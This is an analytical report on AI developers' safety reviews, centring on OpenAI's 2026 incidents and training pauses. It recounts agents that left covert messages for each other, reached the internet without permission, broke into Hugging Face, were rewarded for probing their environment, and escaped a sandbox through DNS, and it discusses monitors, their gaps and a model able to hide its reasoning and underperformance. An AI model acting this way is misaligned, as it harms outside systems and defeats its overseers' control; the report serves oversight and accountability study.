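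It is still unclear whether Altman lied or misunderstood Kwon. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the rules required a review, because the companies did not publish their thresholds. A rule based on new capabilities might reasonably exclude a faster or cheaper version of an already reviewed model. According to Murati, the model did get its review, though this depended on one executive asking a lawyer a second time. The case is therefore evidence of an attempt to avoid a check, or of confusion about one, rather than of a skipped review.

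### GPT-4o's week of testing

GPT-4o was the first major model OpenAI released under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023. The framework required staff to score the model's dangerous abilities and the Safety Advisory Group to consider the results. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that testers had compressed this work into one week to meet a May launch date.

Three people familiar with the matter said that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to hurry. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

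A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team confirmed much of this. He agreed that the evaluations took a week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week had been enough to complete them. He had foreseen the problem in April, when he and company leaders, including Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

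OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and it promised to allow more time in future. Both sides agree that the tests took one week, so the dispute is about whether that was enough.

The fallback was a better safeguard than the critics' account suggests. It made rejecting the new model easier, because reviewers could do so without asking leaders to cancel the launch. But it depended on a clearly alarming result. If a test result had been ambiguous on the fifth day, staff would have had two days to investigate, and the advisers even less time to interpret it. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass but objected that OpenAI was treating its new procedure as an afterthought.

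### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

Complaints continued after OpenAI promised more time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the Financial Times had spoken to eight people, and that staff had fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks they found.

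When Obsolete, a publication about AI, asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. The reply did not address the complaint about how much time testers get. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was hard to find even inside the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

Accounts from eight people make the trend credible, but the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates its importance. GPT-4 was a large advance over anything OpenAI had released, while many of the models of 2025 were updates to products already in use. Major models were also coming out roughly 110 days apart, as mentioned earlier, so a company that tested each one for six months would have the next ready for release before it finished testing the last. Companies therefore had to either shorten testing somewhat or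 release less often. Outsiders would need to know which models were tested for only a few days, and how much those models differed from their predecessors, to judge whether that was enough.

Two other developers published their safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which is similar to a system card, about three weeks later. Google had agreed to the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments, which included public reporting on significant new models. It said that it had tested the model and that the release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one about six weeks later. Before xAI published any results, Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

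When a company releases a model before publishing its test results, it may have finished the tests and been slow to write them up, or it may still be testing a model the public already uses. Outsiders cannot tell which until the results appear. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* recounts that Musk said in court in 2026 that he did not know what "safety cards" were, although xAI issues them. The wording may have confused him, since developers usually call them model cards or system cards. If xAI's chief executive had not heard of these documents under any name, he is unlikely to have read one before a release.

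### How a fixed date shrinks a review

If a company keeps its launch date when training runs late, less time is left for testing, even if nobody has decided that safety matters less. Suppose a developer plans to finish a 9.6-week training run six weeks before launch, leaving three weeks for testing, one for the advisers and two for preparing the product. If training finishes three weeks late and preparing the product still takes two weeks, only one week remains for testing and advice together. An overrun of about 30% in training has then cut the time for review by 75%.

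A training run's scheduled start can put similar pressure on the preparations for it. If a company has reserved a cluster from 1 March and its work on protecting the model's weights runs late, staff must either let others use the chips or start the run with weaker protection. None of the OpenAI cases shows a company making that choice, but staff reviewing whether to launch a run would face the same problem if the company had already reserved the cluster.

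Companies can more easily keep a release date when it is disputed whether a review rule applies. In India, a partner deployed the model. GPT-4 Turbo was a variant of an existing model, and Google called its release experimental. Each description gives staff a defensible reason to skip or delay a review, and a close deadline makes them more likely to accept it. A company could reduce this problem by having someone outside the product team decide whether a model needs a review, and only then setting a release date.

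OpenAI's directors did not know in advance about the Indian test, and TechCrunch reports that Altman did not inform them of the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. McCauley testified that the directors could not trust the information they received enough to make informed decisions. Directors who learn of a product only after launch can no longer ask for a delay. They have to ask the company to withdraw something people are already using, which is much harder to justify without evidence of harm.

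On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was delaying the release of its model Astra while it strengthened its security, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The announcement followed weeks of disclosures about AI models breaking into real systems, and came a day after a US senator wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding information about their security. The delay shows that OpenAI could postpone an important release, but it is weaker evidence that a reviewer could make the company do so, because public pressure was already intense.

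### Whether automated tests make up for lost time

Companies can reasonably defend shorter reviews by pointing out that software can run thousands of tests at once. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 attempts. Staff who run 1,000 attempts have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and staff who run 30,000 have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9999^30,000). If an attempt takes ten minutes, one copy of the model would need almost seven months to make 30,000 attempts, while 200 copies would need about 25 hours. Outsiders can therefore learn very little about how well a company tested for faults like this from the number of days it spent testing.

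Other parts of a review do not speed up in the same way. To find out whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to give them time to try the work with it. Repairs also happen one after another. If it takes four days to find a fault, change the safeguards and test again, a week allows one full round and six weeks allow ten. The people who spoke to the Financial Times complained that they had less time to reduce risks as well as to measure them. With GPT-4o, the preparedness team's representative said the tests were complete, but the Safety Advisory Group still had little time to think about the results, and more computers would not have helped with that.

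Automated tests also mainly find problems that someone thought to look for. The Indian user who complained about Sydney was having an ordinary conversation with a search engine. A test writer in 2022 might not have thought to check whether a search engine would turn hostile, though a test writer today would.

A better way to save time is to begin testing before training ends. OpenAI could offer a fallback for GPT-4o because it had already tested an earlier version, and Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4. Early tests leave less to do in the final weeks and can inform the decision to continue a run. The finished model still needs some tests, and those lose the most time when the launch date is fixed.

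Faster testing would have made no difference in India, where Microsoft did not wait for the Deployment Safety Board's decision.

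## The OpenAI research run that continued after warnings in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents (copies of a model that act through software tools) were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages on an internal OpenAI service. They also reached the internet without permission and attacked outside systems to find a way to pass a hacking test. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

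This case concerns training and internal testing, so it is better evidence about decisions to continue than OpenAI's disputed releases, which involved finished products. OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble in late May and again in late June, and the work continued both times. There is much less evidence about how the company decided to start the training runs.

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August. The starting dates of the runs come from a talk that OpenAI gave three weeks earlier at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI chose to give the talk instead of publishing a written account at that point. The programmer Simon Willison turned the talk into a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*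 (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed, by OpenAI's account | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | | | Started training an experimental model |
| 12 May | An agent in training left the first message for other agents | Nobody mentioned | Continued training |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the internal service | An internal team, at about this time | Continued training |
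| 11 June | | | Started training a "highly persistent" model |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test | On-call responders | Let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashed the internal service | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | | Resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI | Continued testing |
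| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A new alert led staff to the agents | Security staff, then executives | Stopped the test and disclosed its role |
| 25 July | | | Stopped all training and use of the prototype |

### The start of the two runs

OpenAI began RL training for several research models in May and June. When the company spoke of a training run on 7 May, Willison first wondered whether it meant a test, but he concluded that it meant training because the speakers mentioned a reward signal. The technical report supports this conclusion, since it places the first incidents, on 8 and 12 May, in training runs.

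The 11 June run almost certainly produced the prototype behind the intrusion. OpenAI says it trained this prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company also says more than one run contributed to the model, so the two dates may not cover all of its training.

Neither of OpenAI's August publications describes anyone approving either run before it began, or mentions a forecast of what the models might do. The Preparedness Framework did not require approval to start a run, so staff would not have broken any published rule by launching both without a safety review.

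The June launch is the more important of the two because by 11 June OpenAI had already directly observed agents on its research systems communicating and reaching the internet without permission. It had made that observation about two weeks earlier, and the new model then trained while agents could still do both. A launch review could have caught this if the team that made the observation had reported it to the reviewers, but OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

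### The observation in late May

OpenAI disclosed on 26 August that an internal team had observed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about the time they occurred. It has not named the team or described its job. The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported on 10 August that staff did not notice the problem for weeks.

No published rule required that team to stop the run. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development only for a model that reached the Critical level, and OpenAI has not published a rating for this prototype. The company also had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but it began to write specific triggers for reporting behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents only after the intrusion. Staff in May therefore probably had to judge for themselves whether they had seen a safety incident, a security breach or an ordinary bug.

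There is no evidence that anyone with the power to stop the run considered doing so. The most likely reason training continued is that the observation never led anyone to decide whether to continue.

### The alert that did not stop the test

The alert of 27 June did lead to a decision. Responders traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and found that agents were using the internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

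OpenAI does not say why the run continued after the warnings. The intrusion at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Signs of hacking may have looked normal during a hacking test, which is a good reason to have someone outside the test decide when the behaviour has gone too far. Stopping the test would have caused little disruption compared with stopping a training run, because staff can repeat a test and the model's weights are unaffected.

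It is also unclear who made the decision. "Advised" could mean that the on-call staff made a recommendation to someone more senior, or that their advice settled the matter. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that staff lacked clear rules in June.

### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service, interrupting work that had continued despite an alert. The next day, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's developer.

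OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time or see why communication between agents mattered. But responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Both statements can be true if only the people on call knew about the June findings, but then the leaders approved the repairs without information the company already had.

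The tests resumed on 7 July. Somebody had to decide to restart them, so this was the clearest opportunity for a go/no-go review. OpenAI mentions no such review and does not name the person who approved the restart. Agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. Staff launched further groups of agents on 10 and 11 July, which gave them at least two more opportunities to check what the first group was doing.

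Fixing the known security holes, a reasonable response in conventional security, was poorly suited to this case because the agents had learned to look for new ones, and neither the fixes nor deleting the messages changed the model.

### Discovery and shutdown

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until a week after it ended. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents. The next day, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack.

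Staff then stopped ExploitGym within about a day of the alert, but stopping the model took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's model family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. That was five days after the company had linked its agents to the attack and about 60 days after staff's first observation. On 29 July, staff found one more checkpoint from the same family still running.

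OpenAI paused other training in August and September. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the missed warnings as central, and OpenAI has more or less accepted this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

### Checks that did not reach a prototype

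The prototype had no release date, and only a few staff used it for research. Unless OpenAI treated it as a covered internal deployment, nobody had to write a Capabilities Report on it or ask the Safety Advisory Group for a recommendation. Similarly, European duties to report serious incidents may not cover a model that its developer never put on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

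However, OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part in the intrusion. A second internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release gained administrator access to the company's systems in a separate test on 19 July. A rule that applies only to planned products would not have covered either prototype, even though both could do damage before anyone decided whether to sell them.

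OpenAI also ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It removed the filters that block hacking requests because they would have prevented it from measuring the models' full ability. That reason does not obviously apply to instructions about staying within the task. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 100-fold.

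Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its frontier RL runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That warning would have helped only if the people who received it had also had clear instructions to stop, because in June an alert had reached the right people two weeks ahead and they let the test continue.

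The speed of the work made human oversight harder. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. An anonymous employee told TIME that models had escaped from their test environments before. If staff had grown used to escapes, they may have been quicker to treat a new one as a fault to repair than as a reason to stop.

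### Warnings to executives

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees raised concerns with top executives months before the incident, writing in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a passage reproduced in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

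The New York Times saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than memory alone. But the published passages do not give the date of the emails or say which tests they concerned. The executives' answer was about a release schedule, but the prototype did not have one. Release pressure could still have affected the prototype indirectly, because OpenAI tested it on the same systems as GPT-5.6 Sol. The exchange is therefore evidence of how executives weighed monitoring against speed in tests before release, but it does not show that they rejected a request to stop this run.

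*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same story, cites employees who said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most of the daily security decisions and that Altman was not deeply involved. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designated would have made the final decision on a dangerous model. The two arrangements could have coexisted, but an employee who wanted to stop a run might not have known which one applied.

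OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took every security report seriously and had channels for raising concerns. Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, called for replacing its management and holding the board liable if it did nothing.

### What the training rewarded

OpenAI also found a cause in the training itself. During at least one run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, especially when the tools they needed were missing or broken. The grading software sometimes gave them a positive reward for solving the task this way, which made the behaviour more likely. In one case an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward.

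Willison (2026) suspected early on that training was the main cause of the incident. If so, letting the run continue was unusually risky, because each further week of training could strengthen the habit, whereas most faults in a test environment stay the same until somebody repairs them. OpenAI writes more cautiously that the rewards "may have contributed" to what the prototype did in July.

A review of the training tasks before launch could have caught part of the problem. Some tasks depended on a missing file or on web links the agents could not open, and a program can check whether each task's materials are available. If 1% of a run's 100,000 tasks were broken, a reviewer who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99^300). That would show that a fault exists, but nearly all of the 1,000 broken tasks would remain. OpenAI says the scale of its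 training makes it difficult to ensure that every task works as intended. Reviewers could also ask before launch whether the grader checks how an agent reached its answer. They would have been far less likely to find the unknown software flaws that the agents later used.

The July tests had a similar weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were thus about 47 times as likely to discuss one of them as one of the other 700 tasks ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). OpenAI needed to keep unsolved tasks, because a test of new abilities must include problems that older models failed. But it could have limited how long agents worked on them, or rewarded agents for reporting that a task seemed impossible.

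Some of the evidence would have appeared only after launch. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that, during one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data, rose sharply. Someone who monitored only the overall rate would have seen little reason to stop, so a continuation review would have needed people or software to judge how serious the cases were. OpenAI has not said whether its monitors covered this run at the time.

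### What outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their investigation. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice to clarify questions and examine more data, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning.

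OpenAI limited the period to 26 June–13 July, and almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and whether its planned repairs would work. The 27 June alert fell within the period, but none of the questions covered why staff had let the test continue.

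The investigators could not run the prototype, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged making some editing decisions to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

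Another weakness of the analysis was that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion, because there was too much material for three people to read. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. One online critic argued that this method would fail against a model that was seriously trying to deceive its investigators. Another was surprised by how many limits OpenAI had set, but credited the company with allowing the extra visits and wondered whether the limits were mainly meant to protect research secrets.

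METR called the investigation an excellent precedent. Its examination of the agents' behaviour was unusually open, and few companies have let outsiders read so much of a model's reasoning. But METR had publicly urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, as The Decoder reported. The terms of this one did not cover the training or the decisions of OpenAI's managers, both likely causes.

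### Unanswered questions about OpenAI's managers

OpenAI and the outside investigators have published more than 120 pages on the incident, mostly about the agents. They leave open several questions about the people in charge:

- Who approved the runs of 7 May and 11 June, and did anyone assess their risks first?
- Whom did the internal team tell in late May?
- Did anyone senior confirm the decision of 27 June?
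- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and had that person seen the June findings?
- Did the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee know of any warning before 19 July?

Whether the committee's members knew of the warnings matters because the committee later oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident, according to a July statement quoted by Fortune. If they knew, they were overseeing an inquiry into a failure they had shared in. If they did not, the board's power to reverse a decision was of no use during the six and a half weeks when it might have prevented the attack.

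Emails, schedules and chat records from May to July could answer most of these questions. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and Axios reported that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

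## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

Between late July and 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped or postponed work on its most capable models four times. These are the clearest public cases of the company halting its own training. The pauses affected different kinds of work, though news reports often merge them into one or two. Three interrupted training, testing or other model use that was already under way. The other, a hold on the largest planned RL run, may have delayed the run's start.

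| | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt in research clusters | Hugging Face intrusion | Use of frontier models in runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Other research; a limited way to run code soon returned | New security controls, checked for each workload | Varied by workload |
| Pause of RL for release models | Probably the intrusion | RL training on the latest models OpenAI meant to release | Other research and customer products | Stronger research systems and wider monitoring | Two weeks |
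| Hold on the largest planned RL run | The intrusion and early evidence about Astra | A large run for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment | Start unknown; ended 28 August |
| September pause | A research model's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use by the most capable models | ChatGPT and the public programming interface | Confidence in additional safeguards | 20 September to 1 October |

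OpenAI did not say in its August announcements who ordered the stops, and press reports attribute the September pause only to the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the decisions would have belonged to Altman or someone he designated. Pachocki and Brockman publicly explained the August measures but may not have decided on them.

### The halt after the intrusion

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause applied to frontier models in any run that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. This would have stopped some training too, because a model in RL training uses inference to produce its attempts.

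OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. Staff then reviewed the workloads (training runs, tests and other jobs on the cluster) one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI has not said how many workloads failed this review or who approved the ones that passed.

### The two-week pause of RL training

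OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, including some of the training for Astra. During the pause, staff attacked the company's own research systems to find weaknesses, strengthened them and extended the monitoring. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products and other research continued. The August announcement does not mention a pause in pretraining.

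OpenAI did not give dates for the two-week pause, but it described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it probably began by 4 August. On 5 August Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

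The intrusion probably caused the pause, and Astra gave OpenAI a reason to keep stricter controls afterwards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* names both the intrusion and Astra's test results as triggers, but OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August, when the pause had probably already started. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In *Path to Astra*, however, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure, which fits the dates better.

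### The Astra determination

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had not previously rated any model above High. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

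OpenAI based its conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It published more of the evidence on 1 September, when it confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced much less text. It also found and used two zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) during the test.

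Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results are better evidence for a Critical rating than the perfect benchmark score, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found.

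In August, before it had this proof, OpenAI paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. Anthropic had similarly applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without establishing that the model needed it. OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, which an official described as voluntary.

### Restarting one workload at a time

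The August restart rules dealt mainly with where a model ran and what it could reach. Any workload that executed code written by a model needed a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also isolated risky workloads behind several layers of controls, so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. Staff reduced standing access rights and removed shared services that agents might attack. The internal message board that agents had used before the intrusion was on such a service.

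Workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity had to meet the strictest version of these rules. On 18 August some Astra training and tests met them, but a significant number of workloads had yet to move to the new environments. Safety and alignment work moved first, which made sense because OpenAI needed that research to decide whether anything else could restart.

Unlike stopping everything, approving each workload separately lets safe work continue. It also requires staff to make many small decisions, each of which may look harmless. A reviewer can check fairly easily whether a sandbox blocks network traffic. Judging whether a model behaves well enough to continue training is much harder, and OpenAI published no pass mark for that. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls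 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI set separate conditions for staff use of Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, and then a period of restricted use before Astra models became widely available to staff as coding agents.

### The cost of monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI also made monitoring a condition of continuing. The rule covers all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, since 7 August, all other use of Astra with tools.

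Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this system takes roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, although this varies substantially between workloads.

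Monitoring adds less than 20% to the computing for a whole run, because the 20% applies only to the model's attempts. If an RL run uses 80% of its computing on those attempts and the rest on adjusting the weights, monitoring adds 16%, so a ten-week run takes 11.6 weeks on the same chips. A cluster that did nothing but such runs would spend about seven weeks a year on monitoring (52 × 0.16 ÷ 1.16), which would cost about $165 million a year for the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. eWeek's figure of a fifth of a cluster given over to policing other models is too high. Even a cluster that did only monitored inference would use one-sixth of its computing for monitoring (20 ÷ 120).

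The monitoring could therefore cost OpenAI more than its pauses did. OpenAI has not said how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something concerning. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to prove the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under the August rule, people had to carry out the pause themselves, though some news reports described it as automatic.

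The rule shifts the burden of proof to staff who want to continue. In June, the on-call staff who let the hacking test continue would have had to show that a critical alert was a false positive, and running out of time would have been a reason to pause. But if monitors miss an action or classify it as minor, the 30 minutes never start, and hacking during a hacking test is easy to classify as normal. Even if everyone met the targets, an agent could also act for up to an hour after the monitors first detected something.

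### The largest run went ahead on 28 August

On 18 August OpenAI said its "largest planned frontier RL run" remained on hold. Staff would first use smaller training runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The company gave no restart date at the time.

OpenAI restarted the run ten days later, on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. The hold probably lasted longer than ten days, because OpenAI wrote that it had held back its larger runs for longer than the two-week pause. If the hold began with that pause, which started by 4 August, it lasted at least 24 days. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

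It is unclear whether OpenAI was deciding to start a run or to continue one. In August it called the run "planned", which suggests that the run had not begun, but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". If the August wording is right, OpenAI kept a frontier RL run from starting for safety reasons, which is rare in the public record. OpenAI did not say in either account who allowed the run to go ahead or what the smaller tests found.

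The run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it did not delay the version OpenAI was about to release. Altman likewise said OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

### What the framework required

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI began restricting Astra earlier than the framework required, before it was sure whether the model was Critical. But the restrictions were less strict than the halt required for a Critical model, because OpenAI let work that met the new controls continue.

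OpenAI could argue that it complied, since it listed the new controls in the same announcement as the determination. On that view, it had the specification ready the morning after it reached its conclusion and did not need a general halt. This argument is consistent with the wording. OpenAI also judged for itself whether the controls would "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development.

OpenAI made the same judgment about the release, concluding on 1 September that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the possible Critical rating. Under the framework, a Critical rating does not ban a release. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

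The evidence for the release was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July intrusion, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

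Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could hide deliberate underperformance and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra evaded monitors on its own initiative. But the new conditions for training depended heavily on reading the model's reasoning, so the safeguard that justified continuing was becoming less dependable as the models improved.

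### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model got out of a restricted training environment. The model, working as an agent on an information-retrieval task, had used its built-in search tool and had failed to reach search engines directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A DNS lookup sends a short message to an outside server, so a sandbox that blocks web pages but allows lookups still has a channel to the internet. The agent used this channel to contact a public chatbot, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

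OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. This was well within the August target and far faster than OpenAI's response in July. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed to stop the agent. By November, OpenAI had a system that automatically stops work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and a halt order now cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

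OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its latest models, and its incident report ties the pause to the escape. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September but later dated it from 20 September, the day of the escape. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer, so Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, linked the pause to those incidents and dated the decision to 25 September.

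This pause was wider than those in August and followed a less serious incident. OpenAI also decided not to restart the run in which the agent escaped. The run's scoring had already penalised such behaviour without preventing it, so OpenAI planned to begin a new run with more alignment training. It is unclear from press accounts whether the abandoned run was the large one that OpenAI had restarted on 28 August, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI ever finished its largest run.

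The escape also casts doubt on the August restart decisions. OpenAI had designed its new controls so that one break-in could not open a path to the internet. Yet 23 days after the largest run restarted, a single configuration error gave a model limited internet access. The affected environment may have lacked some of the new controls, which would mean OpenAI had let frontier training continue without them.

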